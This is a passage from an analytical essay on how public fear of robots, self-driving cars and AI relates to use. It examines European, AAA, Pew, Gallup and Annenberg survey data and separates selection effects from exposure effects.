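Gnambs and Appel express these changes in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. The general view fell by 0.21 and comfort with robots at work by 0.30. If answers follow a bell curve, a random person from the 2017 survey will be more comfortable with a robot at work than a random person from the 2012 survey about 42% of the time, compared with 50% if comfort had not changed. Gnambs and Appel note that the changes are about as large as those produced by campaigns to change people's attitudes, although there was no such campaign.

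Gnambs and Appel offer two explanations. The first is that people are drawn to a technology's advantages while it is remote and give more weight to its drawbacks as it gets closer. This fits robots at work, but people became slightly more comfortable with surgical robots and driverless cars, which were also getting closer. The second is that news stories increasingly warned that robots would take jobs. That would explain why attitudes to robots at work worsened most, though the study didn't measure what people had read or watched.

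Opinions fell much further than average in Sweden and Denmark, which were still among the most favourable countries in 2017, but hardly changed in Portugal and Italy. Part of the overall decline therefore came from countries that had been unusually enthusiastic.

Each survey sampled different people, so the surveys can't show whether people changed their minds after they began working with robots. Tuuli Turja and Atte Oksanen (2019) found in Eurobarometer data that people who had used robots were more willing to accept them at work. As with computers, the users may have differed from non-users beforehand. Workers who hate robots can look for jobs without them, and managers may give new robots to the workers who seem keenest.

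If both results are right, robots became less popular in Europe while the people who had used them liked them more. Both can be true because most Europeans had never worked with a robot and knew about them mainly from the news. A few more satisfied users each year could not make up for growing doubts among everyone else.

Japan has long had many robots and a reputation for loving them, so it should be a good place to see whether people who live among robots fear them less. Christoph Bartneck and colleagues (2007) questioned people in seven countries and found that the Japanese were less positive about robots than the stereotype suggests, while the Americans were the most positive. About half the participants came from online communities devoted to Aibo, Sony's robot dog, so they weren't typical of their countries. People who had interacted with an Aibo thought better of robots, but owning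 one did not improve their attitude.

Karl MacDorman and colleagues (2009) compared staff at a Japanese and an American university. The Japanese reported many more experiences with robots. In tests of automatic associations, however, both groups linked pleasant things more strongly with humans than with robots, and weapons more strongly with robots. Gnambs and Appel reviewed this research and found no conclusive support for the belief that the Japanese love robots. They cite one study in which Australians viewed robots more favourably than Japanese participants did.

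The number of robots in a country is a poor measure of how familiar its people are with them. Most of Japan's robots have worked in factories, where few people encounter them, so an office worker in Osaka may have little more experience of robots than one in Ohio. The comparison is still evidence against the idea that people become relaxed about robots simply because their country has many.

### Self-driving cars

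The longest series of surveys about fear of an autonomous machine comes from AAA, the American motoring association. In 2016, 75% of the drivers it surveyed said they would be afraid to ride in a self-driving car (Automotive Fleet, *75% of U.S. Drivers Fear Self-Driving Cars*, 2016). A year later, 78% did (Gajanan, *Majority of Americans Fear Riding in Self-Driving Cars, Poll Finds*, 2017). The share then fell to 63%, but had risen again to 73% by May 2018 (Insurance Journal, *American Drivers Grow More Afraid of Driverless Vehicles*, 2018).

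Between those last two surveys, in March 2018, one of Uber's test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona. *Who's Afraid of Self-Driving Cars?* reports that in 2019, when 71% of people were afraid, AAA blamed high-profile accidents. Hardly anyone had ridden in a self-driving car by then, so personal experience can't explain why fear rose and fell in those years.

AAA later changed its method, and AutoVision News' *AVs Fail To Gain Consumer Trust* explains that only the figures from 2021 onwards are comparable. Fear rose from 55% in 2022 to 68% in 2023, according to AASHTO Journal's *AAA: 'Apprehension' Up Over Autonomous Vehicles*, and was 66% in 2024. *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists* (Puma, 2025) reports that it was about 60% in the latest survey, in January 2025. The share of drivers who would trust a self-driving car fell from 15% in 2022, according to Kelley Blue Book, to 9% in 2024,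 then rose to 13% in 2025.

The 2025 survey had 888 participants and a margin of error of 4.4 percentage points. If the 2024 survey was about as precise, the margin on the difference between them is about 6 points, so the latest fall in fear could be chance. The 13-point rise in 2023 is too large to be chance. Robotaxis (driverless taxis) began carrying the public in several American cities during these years, and drivers were at least as afraid in 2025 as in 2022.

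### The Cruise accident

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi struck her and dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. California suspended Cruise's permits that month, and General Motors later gave up the robotaxi business.

The public's fear had already jumped to 68% in the 2023 survey, before this accident, so the accident can't explain the rise. The next survey, which AAA published about five months after the accident, put fear at 66%. AutoVision News reports that Greg Brannon, AAA's director of automotive engineering research, linked the earlier loss of trust to crashes in which drivers had relied too much on the technology already in their cars. If he is right, crashes involving human drivers increased people's fear of self-driving cars.

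The accident may still have kept fear from falling. It may also have caused a burst of alarm that had partly faded by the time AAA ran its survey, as drivers' caution fades after a severe crash. A yearly survey can't detect either effect. A single bad accident can also strongly affect how safe people think self-driving cars are, because it takes so many failure-free miles to show that they are safe.

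### People who ride and people who don't

The market research company J.D. Power (2024) found that 76% of people who had ridden in a robotaxi were confident about riding in a fully automated vehicle, compared with 20% of the general population who hadn't. Among non-riders in cities with robotaxis, 34% were confident. The survey had 3,773 respondents, 773 of them from cities such as San Francisco and Phoenix, according to EVmagz.

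Part of the 56-point gap must come from who chooses to ride. A year earlier, J.D. Power (2023) had described riders as "new-tech adopters". According to CBT News, 47% of them gained trust in the technology during the ride, while 51% already had high trust and kept it. Only 20% of all consumers were comfortable with companies testing the technology on roads near them. These are different questions, so the comparison is rough. Taken at face value, 31 points separated riders from other people before the ride, which is more than half of the gap found in 2024.

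The 47% who gained trust are evidence that riding itself has an effect. This evidence is weaker than measuring trust before and after a ride, because people have to remember how they felt earlier, and someone who enjoyed a ride may exaggerate her former doubts. The same caution applies to a Cox Automotive survey from autumn 2026, in which 83% of riders said their view of autonomous vehicles had improved (Marketplace, *Americans are warming up to the idea of autonomous vehicles, survey finds*, 2026).

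The 34% among city-dwellers who hadn't ridden could mean that seeing robotaxis pass without incident is reassuring, or equally that people in San Francisco and Phoenix were already keener on new technology. Seeing robotaxis doesn't win over most people, though. They are a common sight in Los Angeles County, but *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026) reports that most of the 1,280 residents surveyed by the University of Southern California in spring 2026 doubted the cars' safety, and only 5% had used one recently.

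By February 2026, 5% of US adults had ridden in a driverless car, according to Pew Research Center's *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car* (2026). Of those who had, 40% would be extremely or very comfortable doing so, compared with 5% of those who hadn't, so most people who had ridden in one still wouldn't be very comfortable. Cox's survey found much higher use, 18%, according to Scripps News' *More Americans are open to robotaxis, but many still have concerns*. A rise from 5% to 18% within the year seems too fast, even though robotaxis expanded in 2026, so the two surveys probably reached different kinds of people or respondents understood the question differently.

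Pew's figures also show why satisfied riders barely affect national opinion. The national average is

0.05 × 40% + 0.95 × 5% = 6.75%

which agrees with the 7% that Pew reports for all adults. Suppose that riding caused the whole difference between the groups, with no selection effect at all, and that the number of riders tripled. The national figure would rise only to about 10%. A news story that makes non-riders slightly more nervous can easily cancel that out, and AAA's figure for fear rose by 13 points in a single year.

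Learning about self-driving cars doesn't seem to have the same effect as riding in them. In 2026, 58% of Americans could correctly say what full automation means, up from 43% two years earlier, but J.D. Power's index of public confidence hadn't moved (Pavlov, 2026, *Self-driving cars are clearer than ever, but Americans still won't get in*). People outside America are uneasy too. YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars* found Britons the most wary, with 73% uneasy about driverless cars.

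People can also be willing to ride in driverless cars and still worry about the cars' effects on society. KPBS's *UCSD study reveals public remains skeptical about driverless vehicles* (2026) describes a University of California San Diego analysis of answers from 4,631 members of Pew's panel. About 85% expected driverless cars to eliminate jobs, and 46% expected them to widen the gap between rich and poor. The groups that were more aware of the cars, used the internet more or had more education and income were more willing to ride in one, but also more likely to expect job losses and greater inequality. This counts against a simple version of the affect heuristic, under which people who like a technology should rate all its risks lower. It fits Lee's finding better, since people who approved of the car as a tool were no less worried about its wider consequences.

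### Where comfort grew with use

The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) compares an automated technology in wide use with one that few people have tried, among the same drivers in the same years. About 2,000 drivers a year answered questions about different levels of automation after watching a video that explained them. At Level 2, which most newer cars are equipped for, the car controls its steering and speed, but the driver has to stay in charge. A Level 5 car drives itself anywhere, and nobody can buy one.

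Trust in Level 2 rose over the period, and every worry about it declined, including worries about malfunctions, hacking and loss of control. Trust in Level 5 fell, and so did comfort with the idea of a fully automated robotaxi, bus or private car. By 2025, 47% of drivers were worried about malfunctions at Level 2 and 81% at Level 5.

This is the best evidence in any of the three cases that public fear of an automated machine can fall as the machine becomes common, but it is also evidence that fear of more autonomous versions doesn't fall with it. The researchers did not separate drivers who had Level 2 equipment from those who didn't, so they can't show that using the equipment reduced fear. AAA's first survey, in 2016, supports that explanation. Drivers with semi-autonomous features trusted such features much more than other drivers did, although people who buy them may trust them already.

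The levels differ in control as well as familiarity. A Level 2 driver can take the wheel at any moment, and people dread a hazard less when they feel in control of it. The results for trains suggest that control isn't the whole explanation either. Drivers became more comfortable with fully automated trains and subways over the same years, although a passenger has no more control over a train than over a robotaxi. Trains differ from robotaxis in other ways, though, since passengers never drove them and they can't leave their rails.

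The Foundation also asked 316 drivers twice, in 2019 or 2020 and again in 2024 or 2025, which level of automation they would be most comfortable owning. Of those who first chose Level 5, 57% later chose a lower level. About half of those who had wanted little or no automation moved up, mostly to Level 2. Some of this movement towards the middle would happen by chance, because people who start at either extreme can move in only one direction. But if views had not really changed, about as many drivers should have moved up as down. Instead, more moved to less automation (about 35%, weighting each group by its size) than to more (23%). These drivers weren't a representative sample, but they are the only people in the three cases whom researchers followed for years.

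The other evidence mostly agrees. People who had used computers, robots or robotaxis were more at ease with them than people who hadn't, but at least part of that difference existed before they used them. The wider population became more comfortable with automation that a person supervises. Fear of machines that act on their own did not fall steadily as those machines spread, and it rose after accidents and perhaps after warnings about jobs.

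There are exceptions in both directions. Europeans became slightly more comfortable with robot surgeons between 2012 and 2017, although few of them are likely to have encountered one, and owning a robot dog did not improve people's opinion of robots. The most recent American figures may be the start of another exception. In autumn 2026, 55% of Americans told Cox that they were open to using a robotaxi, and the company's researchers saw signs that attitudes were changing. If fear falls over the next few years while the number of riders multiplies, self-driving cars will be the first of these machines to act on their own and become less frightening to the population as a whole.

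## How AI users and non-users differ in their fears

AI users often expect less harm from AI than non-users do, but the size of the difference depends on which harm they are asked about. The most detailed evidence comes from *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 1,320 American adults by the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, conducted between 16 June and 19 July 2026. The centre grouped people by how often they had used AI in the past month. The 253 non-users hadn't used it, the 583 light users had used it between once and "a few times", and the 483 heavy users had used it many times or almost every day.

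The table gives the percentage in each group who expected AI to have a negative effect over the next ten years, and the percentage who expected a positive one.

| Effect on | Negative: non-users | Negative: light users | Negative: heavy users | Positive: non-users | Positive: heavy users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The country overall | 54 | 40 | 29 | 9 | 29 |
| Education and skills | 49 | 42 | 31 | 14 | 44 |
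| Children's safety online | 66 | 63 | 55 | 9 | 13 |
| Accuracy of online news | 57 | 50 | 49 | 7 | 19 |
| The environment | 54 | 47 | 46 | 8 | 21 |
| Jobs | 58 | 59 | 57 | 7 | 16 |
| Privacy and data security | 68 | 69 | 69 | 6 | 7 |

With groups this size, the margin of error on a difference between non-users and heavy users is about 10 percentage points, so the 25-point gap in views of AI's effect on the country is too large to be chance. The groups gave nearly the same answers on jobs and privacy, though the survey could have missed a true difference of a few points.

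Among heavy users, as many expected AI to have a negative effect on the country as a positive one, and 37% expected the two to balance.

### Hope and worry about different things

AI use seems to be linked more consistently to greater hope than to less worry. In an earlier Annenberg survey, from February and March 2026, 31% of non-users and 72% of heavy users expected AI to help medical research, while 12% and 36% expected it to help government services. But similar shares of the two groups expected it to harm mental health (47% and 45%) and the creative arts (41% each).

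One explanation is that users can see some of AI's effects for themselves. A parent who watches a chatbot explain fractions to her son learns something about AI and education, but not what the company will do with the conversation, so she has no new reason to be calmer about privacy. This would also explain why these results only partly fit the affect heuristic, the tendency of people who like a technology to rate all its risks lower.

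Heavy users were about as likely as non-users to expect AI to harm jobs and privacy, but more likely to call the effect "somewhat" negative. On jobs, 41% of non-users expected a "very negative" effect, compared with 32% of light users and 26% of heavy users. On privacy, the figures were 51%, 46% and 39%. Matt Levendusky, a political scientist at the Annenberg Public Policy Center, comments in the centre's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* that heavy users' optimism "disappears" on privacy and jobs. That is true of the totals but goes a little too far, since heavy users expected milder harm.

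Non-users were also less sure of their views. On jobs, 14% gave no opinion, compared with 5% of heavy users. Among people with an opinion, 67% of non-users and 60% of heavy users expected harm to jobs, still a small gap.

Annenberg found that 60% of both heavy and light AI users opposed new data centres in their area, compared with 64% of non-users. By contrast, Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026) reports that two thirds of people who use AI several times a day would support a local AI data centre. Those people made up 18% of its sample, while Annenberg's heavy users made up 34% of adults, so the most committed users may differ from people who merely use AI often. But only 17% of Annenberg's heavy users supported new data centres, so the narrower definition is unlikely to explain the whole difference. The wording of the questions may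 also have mattered.

Support for regulation also varies little with use. Annenberg found that 71% of non-users and 63% of heavy users thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. Navigator Research's *Views of AI and Data Centers* found that both users and non-users preferred more regulation.

### The same pattern in other surveys

NORC, a research organisation based at the University of Chicago, asked 1,090 Americans in November 2025 whether AI would make society better or worse over the next twenty years. According to NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026), 31% of people who used AI daily in their personal lives expected it to make society worse, compared with 47% of weekly users, 63% of occasional users and 65% of people who had never used it.

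Occasional users were almost as pessimistic about AI's effect on society as people who had never tried it, but they were much more likely to trust the information it provides. Among occasional users, 56% had at least some trust in that information, compared with 20% of never-users.

NORC suggests that using AI may build trust in it, which encourages more use. But the same figures could arise only because people who already trust AI are more likely to use it.

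In a 2025 Gallup poll, 49% of Americans said AI is just the latest in a long line of technological advances that people will learn to use to improve their lives. Another 49% said instead that AI is very different from earlier advances and threatens to harm people and society. BetaNews' *Half of Americans think AI is a threat, the other half don't* reports that 71% of daily users of generative AI chose the first description, compared with 35% of people who never used it.

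The question combines two opinions that people can hold separately. Someone may think that AI is very different from earlier technologies and will do much good, or that it is an ordinary technology and will do harm, as leaded petrol did. Gallup's result is still relevant to the argument from earlier machines, because it shows that the people who use AI most are the most likely to regard it as one more machine.

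Gallup found smaller gaps between users and non-users of older products. The gap was 27 points for voice assistants such as Alexa and about 20 for smart devices, compared with 36 for generative AI. If the gap exists mainly because enthusiasts try new products first, it should shrink as a product reaches everyone else. These figures fit that explanation, but they would also fit if talking to a chatbot changes people's minds more than owning a smart thermostat does.

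Chapman University, which has surveyed Americans' fears since 2014, asked about AI for the first time in 2026. According to Popular Science's *For the first time, artificial intelligence is a top 10 fear*, 51.9% of more than 1,200 respondents feared that AI would harm the political process and 49.7% feared that it would hurt the economy. In Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most*, reporter David Brancaccio says that people who use AI a lot worried about it less. He said he couldn't tell from the data whether familiarity had built trust or whether people who like technology are optimists by nature.

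### Fear for jobs

Survey results differ most on jobs. The Economic Innovation Group, an American research organisation, surveyed more than 1,500 workers for *Peeling the AI Anxiety Onion*. Workers who didn't use AI were 31 percentage points more likely than users to call it a threat to the availability or quality of jobs, and 18 points more likely to call it a threat to their own careers.

Annenberg found almost no gap on jobs, perhaps partly because its population differed from EIG's. EIG questioned only workers, while many of Annenberg's non-users had no job. The questions also differed. EIG's respondents had to call AI a threat, an opportunity or neither. A heavy user who expects some job losses but benefits from AI herself might not choose "threat", yet still tell Annenberg that the effect will be "somewhat negative". Annenberg did find a difference in strength of feeling, which is consistent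 with this.

EIG also compared AI use with other predictors of worry, including four pessimistic beliefs: that America no longer values hard work, that good jobs are hard to find, that capitalism is bad, and that the respondent's own career is unsatisfying. Together, these beliefs accounted for about 47% of what EIG's model could explain about fear for jobs in general. AI use accounted for 37–38%, and characteristics such as age, income and party accounted for the rest. A worker who already thinks the economy treats her unfairly may both avoid AI and expect it to take jobs. If so, giving her a chatbot would do little to address her reasons for worrying.

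People's fears for their own jobs show a different pattern. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's spring survey, 26% of non-users, 27% of light users and 31% of heavy users were worried that they would lose their job or some of their hours because of AI. The higher figure for heavy users doesn't show that use makes people more anxious, because 43% of the non-users weren't working, compared with 26% of heavy users. Among people with jobs, about 46% of non-users, 39% of light users and 42% of heavy users were worried. Only about 110 of the non-users had jobs, so these differences could easily be chance.

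In a Gallup survey of 23,717 employees in February 2026, workers whose employers had adopted AI were more likely to fear losing their jobs to technology. Of these workers, 23% thought it at least somewhat likely that new technology would eliminate their job within five years, compared with 18% of all workers (O'Brien and Sanders, 2026, *‘I don’t need help’*, Associated Press). Since about four in ten workers had employers that had adopted AI, the figure for everyone else must have been about 15%.

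The 23% figure is for all staff at those employers, including people who don't use AI. Around half of American employees use AI at work no more than once a year, and many people ignore the tools their company provides. Employees rarely decide whether their company adopts AI, so their own enthusiasm can't explain the result. But companies adopt AI first where it can do much of the work, and people in those jobs have better reason to worry. An accountant whose firm has just bought an AI bookkeeping system may be more anxious than a roofer because she understands that AI could do much of her work.

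### The young use AI more and worry more

A result from Pew's February 2026 survey seems to conflict with the finding that users are calmer. Olson's *The people who use AI the most are also the most worried* reports that 66% of adults under 30 used chatbots and 48% expected AI to harm society, compared with 23% and 35% of people aged 65 and over. Olson concludes that these numbers contradict the comforting story that people stop fearing a technology once they use it.

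The numbers describe age groups, however, and don't show whether the young people who use chatbots are the ones who worry. Suppose we take 100 people from each age group and fill in the missing details with invented numbers that match Pew's totals:

| | People | Expect harm | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30, users | 66 | 26 | 39% |
| Under 30, non-users | 34 | 22 | 65% |
| 65 and over, users | 23 | 5 | 22% |
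| 65 and over, non-users | 77 | 30 | 39% |

The younger group uses AI more and worries more, the same pattern Pew found. Yet within each age group, users worry much less than non-users. Across all 200 people, 35% of users expect harm, compared with 47% of non-users. Statisticians use the term "ecological fallacy" for inferring what is true of individuals from what is true of their groups.

In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's survey, adults under 30 were more negative about AI than those aged 65 and over, but also more likely to have used it recently. Of the younger group, 47% expected AI to have a negative effect on the country, compared with 30% of the older group, and 15% hadn't used AI in the past month, compared with 34%. Users were still less negative than non-users, and the center reports that this gap remained after adjusting for age, party, gender, education, income, race and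 religion.

Olson's figures show that widespread use of AI is not enough to stop a generation from worrying about it. He reports that in Pew Research Center's February survey, 37% of people under 30 expected AI to harm them personally, compared with 28% of those aged 50 and over. Young people have other reasons to worry, and Olson points to recent graduates' difficulty finding work. If using AI does reduce worry, the effect is too small to outweigh whatever makes young people more pessimistic.

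### Fear of extinction

None of these questions is about takeover. The closest result is about extinction, which worried frequent users more than non-users. YouGov asked 1,000 American adults between 7 and 11 April 2023 how concerned they were that AI would end the human race. Of those who used AI tools somewhat or very often, 63% were at least somewhat concerned, compared with 37% of those who never used them.

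In YouGov's polling, 69% of never-users and 70% of frequent users were concerned that nuclear weapons would end the human race, so general anxiety alone doesn't explain why frequent users were more concerned about AI. But never-users were less concerned about some of the other dangers on the list, so part of the gap may not be specific to AI.

Age probably explains some of the 26-point gap between frequent users and never-users, since 60% of adults under 30 were concerned about extinction by AI, compared with 30% of those aged 65 and over. But age can't plausibly explain the whole gap, because about 93% of frequent users would then have to be under 30 and about 93% of never-users 65 or over.

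The date also matters, because ChatGPT was four months old and, a few weeks earlier, more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause on some AI development. People who already used AI tools regularly were likely to follow news about AI, and so to have heard the warnings. Frequent users were at least as likely as other Americans to support a pause, but they were more likely to oppose one and much less likely to be unsure, which suggests that they had thought about the subject more. They may also have been surprised by how much the new chatbots could do.

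By 2026 about half of American adults used chatbots, so the typical user was no longer an early adopter, and the pattern may have changed. The recent surveys by Annenberg, NORC and EIG can't show whether it has, because the questions they broke down by use didn't mention extinction or loss of control. Annenberg asked about thirteen areas, from medical research to household utility bills, but not about whether people would stay in charge. Heavy users worry less about AI's effect on the country in general, but that doesn't show they are less afraid of takeover. In the only one of these polls that named an extreme outcome, heavy users worried more.

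### Selection and exposure

Users and non-users may differ in their fears partly because people's existing attitudes affect whether they use AI (a selection effect) and partly because using AI changes their attitudes (an exposure effect). Surveying people only once can't separate the two effects.

Annenberg's headline result shows why. Let x be the percentage of heavy users who would expect a negative effect on the country if they had never used AI. The gap between non-users and heavy users then has two parts:

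54 − 29 = (x − 29) + (54 − x)

The first bracket is the exposure effect, and the second is the selection effect. If x is 54, use has caused the entire 25-point gap. If x is 29, use has changed nothing. If x is 20, use has made heavy users 9 points more pessimistic, although they are still 25 points less pessimistic than non-users. The survey measured the 54 and the 29, but nobody can observe x because the heavy users have already used AI.

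Researchers try to estimate how using AI affects people's fear of it by comparing users with similar non-users. Annenberg did this by controlling for age, party and other characteristics. When it considered use and awareness together, how much people had used AI predicted their outlook, but how much they had heard about it did not. This makes it less likely that users are calmer just because they read more about AI. But two women of the same age, income, party and religion can still differ in how much they like new technology, and that may determine which of them uses a chatbot. *Who Bears the Risk When Generative AI Enters Transport?* (Rafe and Das, 2026), a similar analysis of an older Pew survey, therefore calls the link between use and attitudes exploratory and non-causal.

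There is good evidence that selection explains part of the gap. Gallup asked employees who didn't use the AI tools they had at work why they didn't. The most common reason, which 46% gave, was that they preferred to keep working as they did. According to O'Brien and Sanders, about four in ten said they were ethically opposed to AI, were concerned about data privacy or didn't believe it could help with their work. Because these people gave their objections as reasons for not using AI, the objections probably came first. About a quarter had tried AI at work and found it unhelpful, so some non-users have formed their opinion from experience.

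British data also suggest that worry discourages people from using AI. Stephany and Duszynski (2026), in *Women Worry, Men Adopt?*, used a government survey of 9,172 respondents from 2023 and 2024. They found that 20.9% of men and 15.5% of women used generative AI for personal purposes at least once a week. The gap was wider among people who were concerned about AI's effects on society, especially on mental health and the environment. Among young, digitally skilled people with strong concerns, it exceeded 45 percentage points. Perceived risk to society was one of the strongest predictors of whether women used AI, but it was a weaker predictor for men.

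Stephany and Duszynski interpret this as women reasonably holding back because of unresolved harms. The survey questioned different people each year, so the researchers matched similar respondents across the two years. They found that greater optimism about AI went with larger increases in women's use, but they couldn't see whether individual women became more optimistic before they started using it. Some women may have become less worried because they had used it.

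People's attitudes toward AI can't fully explain who uses it, since many users would rather avoid it. In Gallup's 2025 survey, 64% of adults said they planned to avoid using AI in their own lives for as long as possible, while 59% used generative AI at least occasionally. So at least 23% of adults used generative AI despite planning to avoid AI. Some probably use it because their employers expect them to, or don't think of the tools they use as AI.

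### What panels and trials can show

A panel survey, which questions the same people repeatedly, could show who was already calm before starting to use AI. If worry falls by 10 points among people who start using AI between two surveys, and by 2 points among those who still don't use it, using AI may have caused the additional 8-point drop. But something else may have changed for the new users at the same time. For example, someone who gets a better job that involves AI might worry less about AI because of the job.

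Annenberg has the beginnings of such a panel, as 1,241 people answered both its spring and summer surveys. Their answers were far from fixed. The correlation between the two surveys was 0.66 for how often people used AI and 0.64 for the effect they expected it to have on the country, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. The centre reports that earlier use didn't predict later opposition to data centres. But its published results don't compare people who started using AI with those who didn't, or report how the views of people who stopped changed.

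People moving between the groups can change the gap even if nobody's opinion changes. In the spring, 46% of non-users and 34% of heavy users expected AI to have a negative effect on the country, a gap of 12 points. By the summer the gap was 25 points, and the share of adults who hadn't used AI in the past month had risen from 16% to 21%. If people who disliked AI stopped using it during those months, they would have made the non-user group more pessimistic. The gap may also have widened by chance, because the non-user groups were small.

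Other studies have followed users for longer or more closely, but they measured different things. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) surveyed 114 people twice, more than a year apart. Their self-reported dependence on AI rose over that time, while their positive and negative attitudes to it both weakened. This is some evidence that people feel less strongly about AI, rather than fonder of it, as using it becomes a habit. The study was small and had no comparison group of non-users, so it can't show whether use caused these changes.

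In *Tailored to you* (2026), participants talked to a chatbot over several sessions. As the sessions went on, they rated it more competent and useful and felt closer to it, whichever version they used. This is better evidence of the effect of exposure than a one-off survey, because researchers recorded the change as it happened. But participants were rating a product, and the NORC figures show that people can trust AI's answers while expecting AI to harm society.

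The most convincing test would be a randomised trial of access. Researchers could recruit 1,000 people who don't use AI and offer a randomly chosen half a free subscription and some training. Because the offer is random, the two halves should be about equally worried at the start. After six months, any difference in worry larger than chance would produce could be attributed to the offer.

Some people would refuse the offer, and some of the others would start using AI anyway. Suppose 60% of the first half and 20% of the second become users, and that 50% of the first half and 54% of the second then expect AI to do harm. The offer turned an extra 40% of people into users and lowered pessimism by 4 points, so the estimated effect on the people it turned into users is

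4 / 0.4 = 10 percentage points

Researchers have to compare everyone who got the offer with everyone who didn't, because comparing users with non-users would reintroduce selection bias. The trial would also need far more than 1,000 people. With 500 in each group, the margin of error on the 4-point difference would be about 6 points. Reducing it to 3 points would take more than 4,000 people, though fewer if researchers also asked about fears at the start and measured each person's change.

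*Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (2025) used a version of this design over five weeks. Researchers asked one group to use an AI for social and emotional purposes for at least ten minutes a day, and another group to use AI as they normally would. The study measured participants' attachment to AI and dependence on it, but not their fear of it. Adding two or three questions about AI's risks, including takeover, to a similar study would take little extra work.

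Even a perfect trial would measure only the effect of AI use on people whom an offer can persuade to try it. It would not measure the effect on those who refuse AI on principle, or show how someone's views might change after five years of use.

### Knowing about AI and wanting to use it

Research on AI literacy gives reasons to doubt that non-users fear AI because they don't understand it. In *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, Stephanie Tully, Chiara Longoni and Gil Appel (2025) found that people who knew less about what AI is and how it works were generally more willing to use it. They propose that AI seems magical to people who know less about it, and that the resulting awe makes them want to try it. Differences in how much people feared AI's effect on humanity did not explain the result.

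If people who know less about AI are more willing to use it, willingness is a poor sign of understanding. Some of the calmer users could have been drawn to AI because they knew little about it, while some non-users may know a good deal about it and have decided against using it. But willingness isn't the same as use. People with more education tend to use AI more, according to NORC, and they may also know more about it, so the heaviest users aren't necessarily the least informed.

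Knowledge and use may affect opinions in opposite directions. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of ChatGPT by Lee and colleagues, which found that people who knew more about the program saw greater risks in it, while people who had used it tended to recognise its benefits. A survey that measures only use would not show this difference.

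Li and colleagues tested which of AI's failures people recognise. They gave 960 Americans scenarios about a fictional chatbot called Waso, based on real incidents. In one, a user asks which African countries begin with K, and Waso wrongly answers that there are none. Participants were widely aware of failures that appear in a chatbot's answers, such as invented facts. They were often unaware of failures that start earlier, such as careless collection of training data. Li and colleagues conclude that people can be good at using AI without knowing about the harmful ways companies may develop it.

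Users may become more careful with a chatbot without changing their opinion of AI as a whole. *Safety Nudges* (2026) describes an experiment in which a tool warned people about risks while they talked to a chatbot. Afterwards, they thought its answers were less consistently correct than they had before, and 27 of 45 participants described being more cautious or less trusting even in conversations without the warnings. But their overall trust in AI chatbots hardly changed.

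## Why concern has not fallen as AI use has spread

In the United States, concern about AI hasn't fallen as more people have used it. It should have fallen if using AI makes people calmer. Since 2021, Pew has asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally concerned and excited. The table shows their answers, from McClain and Park's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), alongside the percentage of adults who told Pew they used ChatGPT, from Gottfried and colleagues.

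| Year | More concerned | Equally concerned and excited | More excited | Use ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37 | 45 | 18 | not yet released |
| 2022 | 38 | 46 | 15 | no figure |
| 2023 | 52 | 36 | 10 | 18 |
| 2024 | 51 | 38 | 11 | 23 |
| 2025 | 50 | 38 | 10 | 34 |
| 2026 | 52 | 37 | 9 | 44 |

Concern rose by 14 points between 2022 and 2023 and has stayed level since, while ChatGPT use more than doubled. Use of any chatbot rose from 33% in 2024 to 49% in 2026, though Pew changed its questions about use in 2026. The 2021 figure for concern isn't strictly comparable with later ones either, because Pew asked that year about "artificial intelligence computer programs" and began with a short definition, as Roser (2026) points out in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*.

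ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, so it is an obvious possible cause of the jump. But few people can have been reacting to their own use of it, because only 18% of adults had tried it by 2023. If 38% of those people were already concerned, the same share as in the general public, and trying ChatGPT made all the rest concerned, the national figure would have gone up by 0.18 × 62, or about 11 points. That is less than the actual rise of 14. Since many users surely didn't react that way, most of the people who became concerned that year had probably heard about the new chatbots without using one.

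The trend was different in a second American series, in which Gallup and Bentley University ask whether AI does more harm than good, more good than harm, or equal amounts of each. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that the "more harm" share fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026.

In 2025 the fall in concern about AI seemed to result from familiarity. Walker (2025), a Google executive, drew this conclusion that January from a survey Google had run with the pollster Ipsos. He wrote in *Global AI Optimism Increases as Usage Grows* that attitudes in 21 countries were becoming more positive as use grew. Google sells AI and had reason to welcome the result, but Gallup's American figures also showed attitudes improving at the time. Over the next year ChatGPT use in America rose by another 10 percentage points, and nearly all of the improvement Gallup had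 recorded disappeared.

Pew's figure hardly changed while Gallup's fell by 9 points, probably because the questions differ. Someone can decide that AI does as much good as harm and still feel more concerned than excited about it. Gallup surveyed people in May 2026 and Pew in June, so neither result reflects reactions to the July break-in at Hugging Face.

### What more users should have done to the total

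Suppose that 60% of non-users and 40% of users are concerned about AI. These numbers are invented, but they make the puzzle precise. When 33% of adults use chatbots, the national share is

0.67 × 60% + 0.33 × 40% = 53.4%

and when 49% use them, it is

0.51 × 60% + 0.49 × 40% = 50.2%

Concern should therefore have fallen by about 3 points between 2024 and 2026, but Pew found a rise of one point. Either concern rose within the groups and offset the expected fall, or the new users kept the views they had held as non-users.

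In a pure selection effect, people who took up chatbots would keep the views they already had. Of the 16 people in every hundred who took them up, 60% would still be concerned, and the national figure would stay at 53.4%. Concern among users would rise from 40% to 46.5%, but only because the newcomers had joined them.

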